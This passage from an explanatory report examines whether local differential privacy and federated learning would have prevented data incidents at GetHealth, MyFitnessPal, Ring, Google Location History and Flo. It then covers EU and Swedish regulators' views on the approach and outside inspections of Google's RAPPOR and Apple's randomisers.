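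### Break-ins and open databases

In 2021 the security researcher Fowler found a database of health records online with no password (*Fitness Tracker Data Breach Exposed 61 Million Records and User Data Online*, 2021). Fowler traced it to GetHealth, a New York company that offers a single point of access to data from hundreds of wearables and health apps. The database held 61,053,956 records, many with a person's name, birth date, weight, height and gender, and had separate sections for heart rate, blood oxygen and sleep. In a sample of just over 20,000 records, 17,764 appeared to come from HealthKit, Apple's system for health data on the iPhone, and 2,766 from Fitbit. GetHealth secured the database within a day of hearing from Fowler, who could not establish how many people the records covered, how long they had been exposed, or whether anyone else had seen them.

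If the data had stayed on the phones and trackers, the database would have been empty, but GetHealth's business was supplying individual records, which federated learning cannot do. A clinic that wants to see a patient's heart rate cannot get it from a randomised reading or from a model trained on a million other people.

A company that wanted only statistics could have stored noisy messages instead. A thief would still have learned who owned a tracker, along with their names and birth dates if the company stored those too. The readings would have been safer, but the thief could have combined all the messages. If a tracker reported daily on something that rarely changes, such as whether the owner's resting heart rate is above 80, a year of reports with fresh noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ would reveal the answer. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a single report would be enough. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore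 protects an archive only if it covers everything the tracker ever sends, taken together.

According to Fortune's *150 Million MyFitnessPal Accounts Have Been Hacked, Under Armour Says* (2018), thieves broke into the diet and exercise app in late February 2018, and its owner, Under Armour, found out about a month later. The thieves took usernames, email addresses and hashed (scrambled) passwords. A year later, Fortune (2019) reported that sellers were offering some of the stolen logins, together with logins from 15 other websites, for less than $20,000 in Bitcoin.

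Neither on-device training nor noise at any $\varepsilon$ would have prevented this. A service with accounts has to recognise its users, and can't do that with randomised email addresses. But the incident does support the simpler half of the argument. According to Fox Business' *Under Armour data breach exposes 150M MyFitnessPal users*, Under Armour said the thieves got no payment card, driving licence or Social Security numbers because the company either did not collect them or processed them separately.

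The month's delay also matters for a company that discards each update after combining it, as Google's 2019 training server did. An intruder who went unnoticed on such a server for a month could read many clean updates as they arrived, unless the phones had added noise at a small $\varepsilon$.

### Employees with access

In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Ring, Amazon's home-camera company. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), until September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos, whether or not they needed to. Between June and August 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague reported him, and her supervisor at first replied that it was normal for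 an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring settled the case, so no court tested these allegations.

This man resembles the poorly informed "curious onlooker" in the 2018 argument. He wanted pictures, and he seems to have chosen most of his victims by the names of their cameras. If he had seen only noisy model updates, he probably couldn't have recovered pictures even at a large $\varepsilon$, because fairly light noise ruins most attempts to reconstruct an image.

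Other Ring employees knew exactly whom they were looking for. In January 2018 an employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. That May, another employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings. An ex-husband may only want to know whether anyone stayed the night. On a question like that, a message at $\varepsilon = 8$ could, in the worst case, take him from an even guess to near certainty, while at $\varepsilon = 1$ he could be at most 73% sure. The defence of large $\varepsilon$ assumes an uninformed observer, which fits the earlier incident but not these two.

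Ring's customers wanted to watch their cameras remotely, so the video had to leave the house. Encrypting it with a key that only the customer held would have prevented Ring's employees from viewing it, without the noise that local differential privacy adds.

Ring's second reason for looking at the videos was product development, for which workers labelled the people and objects in them to train algorithms. Federated learning can replace this work only if the device can label its own data. A keyboard can, because the next word someone types is the correct answer, but a camera has no comparable way to label a dog or a child. In early 2018 Ring removed this reason for opening everybody's recordings by restricting its research to videos that customers had posted publicly, plus recordings from employees, contractors, and their friends and relatives who had agreed in writing.

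The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million and delete models and algorithms derived from the videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group.

Nobody knows how many other Ring employees did the same. The FTC alleged that Ring had no basic system for detecting improper access before February 2019 and learned of the known incidents only because someone happened to report them. Cases like this prove that insiders abuse access to stored data, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

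### Warrants for everyone nearby

A court order can reach data that a company has guarded well against thieves and its own staff. Google's Location History, which over 500 million people had switched on, recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google kept all the records in one central store. From 2016, police used *geofence warrants* to search that store for phones that had been inside a boundary drawn around a crime scene. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The digital-rights group EFF noted that they at one time made up a quarter of all the warrants Google received each year.

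The *Chatrie* case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant covering a 150-metre radius for one hour. Google first gave them location records, without names, for 19 users. The police chose nine and received two hours of movements for each, then asked for the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom federal prosecutors charged with the robbery.

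Some warrants covered far more people. In its brief to the Court, Google (2026) described one for seven areas of Albuquerque that would have included more than 3,000 users, over 1,000 of them attending a funeral service. The main suspect was not among them because he had never switched Location History on. The police withdrew the warrant after Google challenged it. Google also pointed out that data about people unconnected to a crime may be passed on to the defendant, as happened in Chatrie's case.

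In December 2023, Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* announced that phones would store users' Location History. Users could still keep a backup on Google's servers, encrypted so that Google could not read it. By July 2025 Google had deleted its own copies or moved them to users' devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History.

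On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and rested on sufficient grounds. Police therefore generally need a warrant for such data, but they had one in Chatrie's case. Moving the records protected users in a way the ruling did not, because even a valid warrant can't make Google produce records it doesn't have.

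Police can still seek a warrant to search a particular suspect's phone, but they can no longer find suspects by searching everybody's Location History at once. They may still find location data elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023) quoted EPIC's Sara Geoghegan as saying it was unknown whether Google would have unencrypted location data from its other products. Google's terms allowed it to collect such data from searches and other apps.

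None of this protection came from noise. Users can look up their past locations on their own phones, so Google doesn't need a randomised copy. Noise becomes relevant when a company wants to combine data from many phones, for instance to show how busy a restaurant is.

Suppose that a million phones in and around a city each report, with randomised response, whether they are in one particular block, and that the company stores the reports under each user's name. Nineteen phones really are there. The police ask for every phone that reported yes, and then narrow the list to those that also reported yes the next time, when the same 19 phones are still there. On average they would get:

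| $\varepsilon$ per report | Phones there / elsewhere, after one report | Phones there / elsewhere, after two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 / 269,000 | 10 / 72,000 |
| 4 | 19 / 18,000 | 18 / 320 |
| 8 | 19 / 335 | 19 / 0 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the list is useless to the police. At $\varepsilon = 8$, one extra report is enough to pick out the right 19 people, and geofence warrants already worked by narrowing a list in stages. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the noise would leave about 320 people who were never near the crime on a fairly short list of suspects.

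The low setting is safe only if phones report rarely. Location History took about 720 readings a day, so a phone that used $\varepsilon = 1$ for each would reach a total $\varepsilon$ of 720 each day. The noise also limits what the company can learn. Even at $\varepsilon = 8$, a count from a million phones has a standard error of about 18, so the company could barely distinguish 19 people from an empty block at a setting that exposed them to the police. The trade-off is much better for crowds of many thousands than for the dozens of people in a restaurant.

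### When the app sends the data itself

In January 2021 the FTC (2021) accused the developer of Flo, a period-tracking app, of promising to keep users' health data private while passing data from millions of them to outside analytics and marketing firms, including divisions of Facebook and Google. The case involved no break-in. According to the FTC's complaint, users had downloaded the app more than 100 million times since 2016. In the final settlement that June, the FTC required Flo to ask for consent before sharing health information, and to tell the firms that had already received such information to destroy it.

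A lawsuit by users later established in detail how the data left the phone. Flo had built a ready-made component from Facebook, now Meta, into its app. Developers use such components to see which features are popular. *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises testimony from Serge Egelman, a computer scientist who tested the app for the plaintiffs and recorded what it transmitted. New users had to complete a short survey. When a woman chose "I want to get pregnant" and tapped "Next", Flo's code recorded the answer and triggered Meta's code, which sent it to Meta's servers with identifiers that could link it to her Facebook profile.

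When Flo's survey asked when a user's last period had started, the component sent only whether she knew the date, not the date itself. But the calendar screen that followed sent the current day of her cycle, such as 16, from which anyone could work out the date.

In August 2025 a jury found that Meta had violated California's privacy law by eavesdropping on or recording these exchanges without consent, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict the following month. Flo, Google and the analytics firm Flurry had agreed to settlements totaling $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. A lawyer at that firm told the court that up to 1.6 million people might have claims against Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025).

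Keeping the answers on the phone would have prevented all of this, but federated learning would not have guaranteed that. Flo could have trained its cycle predictions on users' phones with strong local differential privacy while Meta's component in the same app kept sending the answers without noise. A privacy guarantee for training updates doesn't restrict what else an app sends. The GetHealth records point to the same weakness, since much of that data apparently came from Apple's health system on the phone before other software uploaded it.

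Noise might also have been most useful in this case. Flo had an ordinary reason to want statistics about its users, and a count doesn't require anyone's true answer. Suppose a million women join, 100,000 of them want to get pregnant, and each phone reports this one fact with noise at $\varepsilon = 1$. Flo could estimate the number to within about 1%. An advertiser who saw a particular woman's "yes" would put the chance that she wanted to get pregnant at 23%, up from 10% before. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the advertiser would be 99.7% sure, so Meta would still have learned almost everything it did without noise.

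The app sent about six such facts for each new user. To keep the total at $\varepsilon = 1$, each phone could report one fact chosen at random, which would raise the error in the count from about 960 to about 2,500. The count would remain accurate enough for most decisions about an app's design. But the advertiser would still learn that the woman used a period tracker, because noise does not hide who sent a message.

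Small $\varepsilon$ also protects against a company that later changes its plans. A firm that holds clean data can find new uses for it, and a regulator who objects has to order the firm and everyone it supplied to delete their copies. If the firm holds only noisy messages, it can't extract more than the original limit allows, even under a new owner or advertising strategy. But the company has to choose to add the noise. Flo's developers decided what their app recorded and which outside code it ran, and they would also have written or chosen the randomiser.

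### Attacks through accounts and devices

Outsiders also got into the accounts of about 55,000 Ring customers in the United States between January 2019 and March 2020, by guessing passwords or trying ones stolen from other services. The FTC alleged that on at least 910 accounts they did more than log in, for example by watching live or stored video. Some used the cameras' speakers to curse at women in bed or threaten families. Stolen logins like those from MyFitnessPal are useful for this kind of attack because many people use one password for several services, and resetting it on one site doesn't change it on the others.

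An intruder who logs in as the owner can see what the owner sees. Adding noise to the messages sent to a training server would not have affected these attacks. Storing the videos at home would not have helped either if anyone with the password could still view them remotely. A second login step, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, would have been a better defence. Ring introduced one in May 2019, and fewer than 2% of its customers adopted it that year.

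If companies moved more data onto devices, attackers would have more reason to target them. A thief might know the phone's passcode, a jealous partner might install spyware, and police might seize the phone of someone they already suspected. Such incidents are mostly missing from breach notices and actions against companies, because they happen to one person at a time and no company has to count them. A fall in reported breaches after a move to on-device storage would therefore overstate the improvement. But a stolen phone usually exposes its owner and perhaps the owner's contacts, whereas anyone who found GetHealth's database could have read 61 million records.

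## Legal evidence: data protection law and regulators' decisions

A company that holds only noisy messages has less information that a thief could steal or a court could order it to hand over. Bhowmick and colleagues also expected such a company to have fewer difficulties with regulators. In the European Union, adding noise on the device helps a company show that it collects little data and protects what it collects. But the noise rarely exempts the company from data protection law, because the server usually knows who sent each message.

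### Duties that noise can help with

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs almost anything an organisation does with personal data. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, is responsible for compliance. Under the principle of data minimisation in Article 5, a controller may use only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. A company that wants to know how many users have switched on a feature can't easily claim to need each user's true answer if noisy answers give the total to within half a per cent. The argument is weaker for a large neural network, because the company can reply that noise at a small $\varepsilon$ would ruin the model, so it needs updates without noise.

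Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR require controllers to build data protection into their systems and keep data secure, taking account of the risks, the cost and the state of the art. The GDPR gives encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as examples, but doesn't mention differential privacy. A Swedish government inquiry nonetheless counted differential privacy as state of the art (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning*, 2026). It concluded that controllers should use such technology where appropriate, alongside access controls and logging. It advised against a general requirement because the right safeguard depends on the data, the purpose and the recipient.

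Local differential privacy may reduce a controller's legal duties most clearly after a data breach. A controller must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If a thief copied one yes-or-no report per person at $\varepsilon = 1$, the controller could plausibly rely on that exception. At $\varepsilon = 8$, it would struggle to do so because nearly every report would be true.

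The randomiser reads the original data before adding noise, and the Swedish inquiry points out that turning personal data into anonymous data is itself processing that must comply with the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation can be jointly responsible as a controller without having access to the data. A company that writes the randomiser and decides what it sends therefore probably needs a legal basis for running it, and has to tell users what it does. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's phone, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. That rule applies whether or not the information is personal.

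### Personal data at ε = 1 and at ε = 100

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a phone reports whether its owner's resting heart rate is above 80, and a server stores the report under her account, she is identified whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the report is wrong 27% of the time, but it is still about her. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, which would make little sense if the definition excluded doubtful statements. Even at $\varepsilon = 0$, when the report is purely random, the server would have a record that her phone took part.

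The value of $\varepsilon$ starts to matter once the server no longer knows who sent the message. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a controller has to consider all the means it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including singling that person out. It may weigh the cost, time and available technology. If nobody is identifiable by such means, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

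Suppose the server strips the senders' details from a million messages, one per user, and later tries to match one message to its sender. Suppose also that it somehow knows everybody's true data. Before it reads the message, each user has one chance in a million of being the sender. The content can favour one user over another by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so after reading it the server can put the chance for any one user no higher than

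$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 999{,}999}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ this is less than three in a million, even for such an unrealistically well-informed server. At $\varepsilon = 8$ it is 0.3%. At $\varepsilon = 100$ it is practically 100%, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a match made with certainty.

Such a match could happen with the 2018 randomiser, which at $\varepsilon = 100$ placed most messages in a tiny cap around the true update. A server that could recompute one user's update, for instance from a backup of her data, could check which unlabelled messages fell in the cap around it. It would recognise her message about three times in four, and would hardly ever mistake another user's message for hers unless their updates were very similar. Someone without a copy of her data might well fail, but a company that keeps its customers' backups in readable form could not easily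 call this method far-fetched.

The GDPR's test applies roughly as follows to a server that receives such messages. These conclusions are readings of the law and do not come from decided cases.

| What the server keeps | $\varepsilon = 1$ per message | $\varepsilon = 100$ per message |
|---|---|---|
| A message under an account name or device number | Personal | Personal |
| Many messages under one lasting code | Probably personal | Personal |
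| One message without any sender details | Probably anonymous | Personal unless the company can show otherwise |

Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned comments that an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The agency passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the agency had not told people about Deloitte. The Court of Justice held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. The comments were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the people who wrote them. The agency could identify them, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not the comments were personal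 data for Deloitte.

The case arose under the EU institutions' data protection regulation, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. A phone company that receives messages through its customers' accounts is in the agency's position. An outside analyst who gets the same messages without account details may be in Deloitte's position. A small $\varepsilon$ makes this more likely, because the messages contain almost nothing the analyst could match to a person. Local noise could therefore make it easier to pass data on, but the company that collected the data would still have to treat its own copy as personal.

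In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this relative test to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. In February 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, urged lawmakers to drop the change. The change will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council agree to it. Even then, it would make little difference to a phone company that knows which account sent each message.

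The Board had addressed trained models in its Opinion 28/2024. According to the Swedish inquiry, the Board expects a controller who calls a model anonymous to be able to show that nobody can extract personal data from it, and to consider testing it against re-identification attempts. The company would find this harder to show for a single update than for a finished model, because a single update is open to gradient inversion. To call messages at $\varepsilon = 100$ anonymous, it would need tests with attacks designed for its own randomiser. The inquiry found no general guidelines for such tests. It warned that the uncertainty leads organisations to degrade data more than necessary, or not to share it at all.

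### The Swedish hospital pilot

In 2022, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, examined how the law applied to a federated learning project. Two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, planned to train a shared model, without exchanging records, to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. IMY chose the project for its first regulatory sandbox, in which it gives an innovator detailed advice over several months, and published its conclusions in March 2023.

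IMY's final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes a plan for two healthcare providers to each train a copy of the same model on patient details such as sex, age and length of stay. Each would send its model's weights to a central server, which would combine them and return the result for another round of training. The providers used no real patient data during the project. They told IMY that the weights might retain patient records, and that either provider could try to extract the other's patient data from the combined model. They thought this would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work.

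One method was membership inference. The attacking provider would run records of its own patients and some invented ones through the shared model, then train a second model on the outputs to detect records used in training. It could then test plausible records, such as one for a woman of 67 with blood group AB, and exclude its own patients. Any other record the second model flagged would probably belong to a heart-failure patient at the other hospital.

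The other method was model inversion, in which the attacker would adjust an invented record until the shared model predicted readmission with near certainty, then conclude that the record had probably been in the training data. This conclusion is unreliable because a good model predicts a high risk for any very frail patient, whether or not it was trained on her record.

IMY could not rule out that the providers would give each other access to patient data. Its *English Summary* describes extraction as "possible, albeit cumbersome". IMY therefore treated exchanging weights as disclosing personal data, which needs a legal basis. It thought each provider appeared to have one for training on its own patients' data, as part of improving the quality of care, but did not settle whether they had one for the disclosure. Swedish law generally makes patient data secret, and IMY did not examine whether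 any exception applied. It said its conclusion did not hold for every form of federated learning.

According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result. They describe the danger as gradient inversion, but in both attacks in IMY's report, the attacker is the other hospital and starts from the combined model. The report describes no trial of either attack, so a promising medical project seems to have ended over a risk that its participants had described but not measured. The caution is still understandable, because two weeks of a specialist's time is a small obstacle under Recital 26.

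IMY listed differential privacy among the remedies worth exploring, but the pilot did not investigate it. If each provider had added enough noise to hide any one patient with a total privacy loss of $\varepsilon = 1$, a membership guess that started from even odds could have been right at most 73% of the time. That limit would have weakened the case for treating the weights as a disclosure. This approach would also have needed less noise than adding it on phones, because a hospital can add noise to a total over all its patients instead of to each patient's data. With two hospitals, the noise in the combined model would have had about twice the variance needed with a trusted server. Whether the predictions would still have been useful depends on how many patients each provider had.

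IMY has since become more encouraging about the technology. In *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025), it recommended that the government fund research into privacy-enhancing technology and that authorities give clearer guidance. It also called for a review of the GDPR, which many Swedish organisations found hard to apply even where the risks were small. In March 2026, it published the results of another sandbox, on trusted execution environments for connected vehicles (IMY, 2026).

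Valadi and colleagues also see a shift in Sweden's regulatory stance, but they base this on the government inquiry of June 2026. That inquiry did not speak for IMY, although an IMY specialist was among its experts. The inquiry wanted public bodies to use these technologies more. It proposed that the National Board of Health and Welfare explore differential privacy in healthcare, and noted a need for guidance on how much privacy loss is acceptable.

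The law has changed less than the tone. The inquiry classed federated learning as data minimisation, and treated sharing the minimised data as processing of personal data. It also stressed that privacy technology does not create a right to share data. The two hospitals would therefore still need a legal basis for exchanging ordinary weights. Other Swedish researchers remain unsure even about encrypted exchanges. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) calls for guidelines on combining partial results under encryption, because those results may count as encrypted personal data.

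### Other regulators' guidance

The EDPS supports federated learning but does not consider it sufficient on its own. *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (AEPD, 2025) introduces a joint report by the Spanish regulator and the EDPS, and presents the method as strengthening data protection in sensitive fields such as health. But the Swedish inquiry, citing the EDPS, says organisations need to combine it with other privacy technology because a model may retain its training data.

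The UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar view in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies. It accepts that either local or central differential privacy can produce anonymous information if the noise is sufficient, but it prescribes no $\varepsilon$. It suggests testing for anonymity by imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person without specialist skills who tries to identify people from public sources. The Swedish inquiry notes that this test excludes break-ins and other crimes. The test also poorly represents the company that runs the server, whose employees have specialist skills and can look people up in its customer records.

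The US standards agency NIST does not fix a value of $\varepsilon$ either. In its 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, it tells readers to interpret $\varepsilon$ together with what it protects and whom users must trust. NIST's answer to who should add the noise in federated learning depends on how the data is divided. Each participant can add a little noise when they all hold the same kind of data about different people. When participants hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a hospital might, they first have to match their records, and adding local noise to the original records would prevent the match. NIST therefore wants the noise added after the matching, either by a trusted participant or through encrypted computation.

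The privacy rules under HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, cover hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a company that sells fitness trackers to consumers. An organisation can take data outside those rules by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including account numbers and device serial numbers. A report filed under a serial number doesn't qualify this way at any $\varepsilon$. Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, and can take the noise into account in doing so. The FTC can still act against companies outside HIPAA for deceptive claims. A tracker company that advertised differential privacy as strong protection while using an $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds might have trouble defending itself.

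### The US ban on noise in official statistics

In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce issued an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, that bans "noise infusion", the addition of random values to a dataset, from statistics issued by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Both agencies must prefer coarsening, such as rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers synthetic data and swapping details between records. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had been about to adopt noise but switched to aggregation and rounding.

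The order puts accuracy first but does not explain what was wrong with noise. North Carolina OSBM (2026), the state's budget office, reports that Census Bureau officials have since said noise erodes trust in the figures because advanced techniques are difficult to explain. This fits poorly with the 2018 claim about transparency, because the Bureau had been open about its use of noise.

Critics expect the ban to do more harm than the noise did. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, writes that the Census Bureau gave up swapping after finding that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published figures. The Bureau then chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that prevented this. The order leaves the confidentiality laws in force, so the agencies must meet the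 same duties with fewer tools. The Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

The ban does not apply to phone data, because it is a department's instruction to two of its own agencies about statistics they publish. Apple and Google can still randomise data on phones. The agencies already hold people's unaltered answers, whereas local privacy is meant to keep such answers from being collected. Even for the agencies, the 2020 census figures stay as they are, and employees may still use noise in journal articles if they say that the views are their own. Some employment statistics will also keep their noise until the Census Bureau updates its agreements with the states that require it.

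## Deployed systems: what outsiders found when they inspected them

Bhowmick and colleagues also expected local privacy to make users' protection more transparent. By the time they wrote, Google and Apple had already put randomisers on millions of devices, and outsiders had inspected both companies' systems. The companies used these randomisers to collect statistics, such as how often people use an emoji, and not to train models. But the randomisers ran on users' own devices, so they are a reasonable test of the claim.

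Outsiders could work out how much noise the devices added, which they normally can't do when a company adds noise on its own server. For Apple's software, this took specialists months of work, and they found that the total privacy loss had no limit. Outsiders could not check what the companies did with the reports they received.

### How RAPPOR worked

Malicious software sometimes changes a browser's homepage, and Google wanted to know which sites were benefiting. Collecting everyone's homepage would have shown this, but a homepage can reveal a good deal about its owner. Google's *Learning Statistics with Privacy, aided by the Flip of a Coin* (2014) announced RAPPOR, which instead estimates totals from noisy reports.

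*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes how the Chrome browser made each report. The browser started with a row of 128 bits, all set to 0. It then applied two hash functions, fixed rules for turning text into a position in the row, to the homepage's domain and set the two resulting bits to 1.

The browser then added permanent noise, keeping each bit's true value with probability 1/4 and otherwise replacing it with a coin toss. It stored the result and reused it for every later report about the same homepage, so someone who collected a thousand reports could at best recover the noisy stored row.

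The browser added fresh noise to the stored row for each report, because an unusual pattern of 128 bits could identify the browser if sent unchanged. It sent a stored 1 as a 1 75% of the time, and a stored 0 as a 1 50% of the time. After both layers of noise, a bit that the homepage had set to 1 arrived as a 1 about 66% of the time, and any other bit did so about 59% of the time.

With $h$ hash functions, and a probability $f$ that a coin toss replaces a bit, the limit on what any number of reports about one homepage can reveal is

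$$\varepsilon_\infty = 2h \ln\frac{1 - f/2}{f/2}.$$

The formula includes the factor $2h$ because two homepages can differ in at most $2h$ bits. Chrome used $h = 2$ and $f = 0.75$, so $\varepsilon_\infty$ was 2.04. The fresh noise lowered $\varepsilon$ to 0.53 for a single report.

Google added up the bits from about 14 million browsers a day and compared the totals with the bits that each candidate site would set. This method could detect only sites on the candidate list. Google divided the browsers into 32 groups with different hash functions so that sites sharing bits would not be confused. Of 8,616 candidates, fewer than 0.5% were detectable above the noise, but they accounted for about 85% of homepages and included 31 domains that Google had not expected. A site needed roughly 14,000 users to be detected.

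This guarantee came from local noise alone, so the limit of 2.04 would have held even if Google had filed every report under its sender's name. But it covered only a single, unchanging value. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of asking people every day for their age in days. The true answer changes daily, so the browser would draw new permanent noise each time, and enough answers would reveal the date of birth. They also concede that the operator can "easily manipulate the process" to learn more than the stated limit allows. Someone who takes part through several devices or accounts sends a separately randomised answer from each.

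### What Chrome's public code revealed

Google built RAPPOR into Chromium, the open-source core of Chrome, so anyone could read it. A settings file that Chromium (2015) published describes each metric, usually names an engineer responsible for it, and shows how much noise it gets. The digital-rights organisation behind Access Now's *Differential privacy, part 3* went through the code and found 135 metrics:

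| Setting | Metrics | $\varepsilon$ for one report | $\varepsilon$ for all reports on one value | Most the odds can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 107 | 2.04 | 4.39 | 81 times |
| Reduced noise | 28 | 3.15 | 7.78 | 2,401 times |

Even the normal setting was weaker than the one in the 2014 paper, which limited any change in the odds about a homepage to a factor of 7.7. The reduced-noise setting was for metrics with fewer than 500,000 reports a day, and engineers needed approval from Chrome's privacy team and the RAPPOR team to use it. The file also allowed a setting with no noise, for non-sensitive data from users who had opted in to usage statistics, but none of the 135 metrics used it.

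Access Now also found a flaw that the $\varepsilon$ values do not reflect. When a website displayed a banner advertising its app, Chrome reported the site's address. If the user dismissed the banner, Chrome reported the address again under a second metric with its own privacy budget. Both reports are evidence that the user visited the site, so together they could change the odds of a visit by a factor of up to 6,561 instead of 81.

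Access Now still thought the system was good for privacy in practice. It judged that none of the metrics covered anything most people would consider very sensitive, and that without the system Chrome would probably have collected the same data with no noise. The first point is debatable, because one metric in the settings file covered the sites a user had allowed to use the microphone, and it had the reduced noise.

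### Why Google gave it up

After three years of running RAPPOR, Google's engineers were frustrated with it. *Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that dozens of engineers had used it for hundreds of purposes, with billions of reports a day, but got no useful result in a substantial fraction of cases. Even with a billion reports, the noise could hide something a million of them had in common.

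They give the example of finding out which applications use which functions of an operating system. With 1,000 applications and 100 functions there are 100,000 combinations, and a clear answer for each would take reports from about a trillion people. If the noise hid only the application and left the function visible, 100 million reports per function would be enough. But the function someone uses can itself be revealing, and the noise would no longer protect it.

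Developers also disliked that they could not explore the data, check odd cases by hand or use standard tools as they normally would, because the reports were rows of random bits. Bittau and colleagues proposed sending reports through an intermediary that removes identifying details and mixes them into large batches, so that users' privacy would not depend on local noise alone.

Chrome's engineers gradually replaced RAPPOR with other ways of collecting data. In *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, Kochi (2018) deleted the RAPPOR code for two older web features because Chrome was using another system, UKM, instead. According to the forum post *Differential privacy code removed from Chromium*, the removal was complete by February 2021. The poster had found no announcement or explanation. The complaints of 2017 are the most likely reason for the removal.

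The post also quotes a Google blog article from about the same time, which said the company had first deployed differential privacy in Chrome nearly seven years earlier and was expanding its use. Chrome no longer used it, as an outsider could find out from the public code, but a casual reader of the article could have concluded that it still did.

### Taking apart Apple's software

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use local differential privacy. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as protecting users' data "even from Apple". Apple first used the technique for emoji, newly typed words, links to pages inside apps, and look-up hints in the Notes app. It did not disclose the $\varepsilon$ it used, although academics and campaigners asked.

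Tang and colleagues looked for Apple's privacy parameters in its Mac software. Apple had not published the code, so they used a tool that partly reconstructs readable code from a compiled program. They traced the running program with a debugger, typed emoji and made-up words to trigger it, and inspected the database where a Mac stored randomised records before sending them. They also found four settings files and changed the values to see what each one did.

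Each record had a privacy parameter of 1 or 2, which is small. But a device could send several records a day:

| Data | Parameter per record | Records a day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links inside apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look-up hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The links feature did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum privacy loss on a Mac was ε = 6 per day. On an iPhone running the somewhat older iOS 10.1.1, the maximum was ε = 14 per day.

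The software topped up this budget every day, and any unused part carried over. If someone used no emoji for 20 days and then typed them in ten languages, their device could send ten emoji records at once. Over a year, the four uses allowed a total privacy loss of 5,840. This total overstates what Apple could learn about any one habit, because a report about an emoji reveals little about which new words someone types. But the privacy loss from emoji reports alone could reach 365 in a year, and at that level differential privacy guarantees practically nothing.

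The true privacy loss for new words may have been higher. With its parameter set to 2, the software used a coin that came up false with probability $1/(e^2+1)$. In the method Apple later published, a report starts as a row of bits with a single 1 in a position set by the word, and the device uses such a coin to decide whether to flip each bit. The rows for two words can differ in two bits. Each of these can change the probability of a report by a factor of $e^2$, for a total of $e^4$, so $\varepsilon = 4$. One of Apple's settings files does list an epsilon of 4 for new words. If the early software worked like the published method, the loss per record was twice what Tang and colleagues counted.

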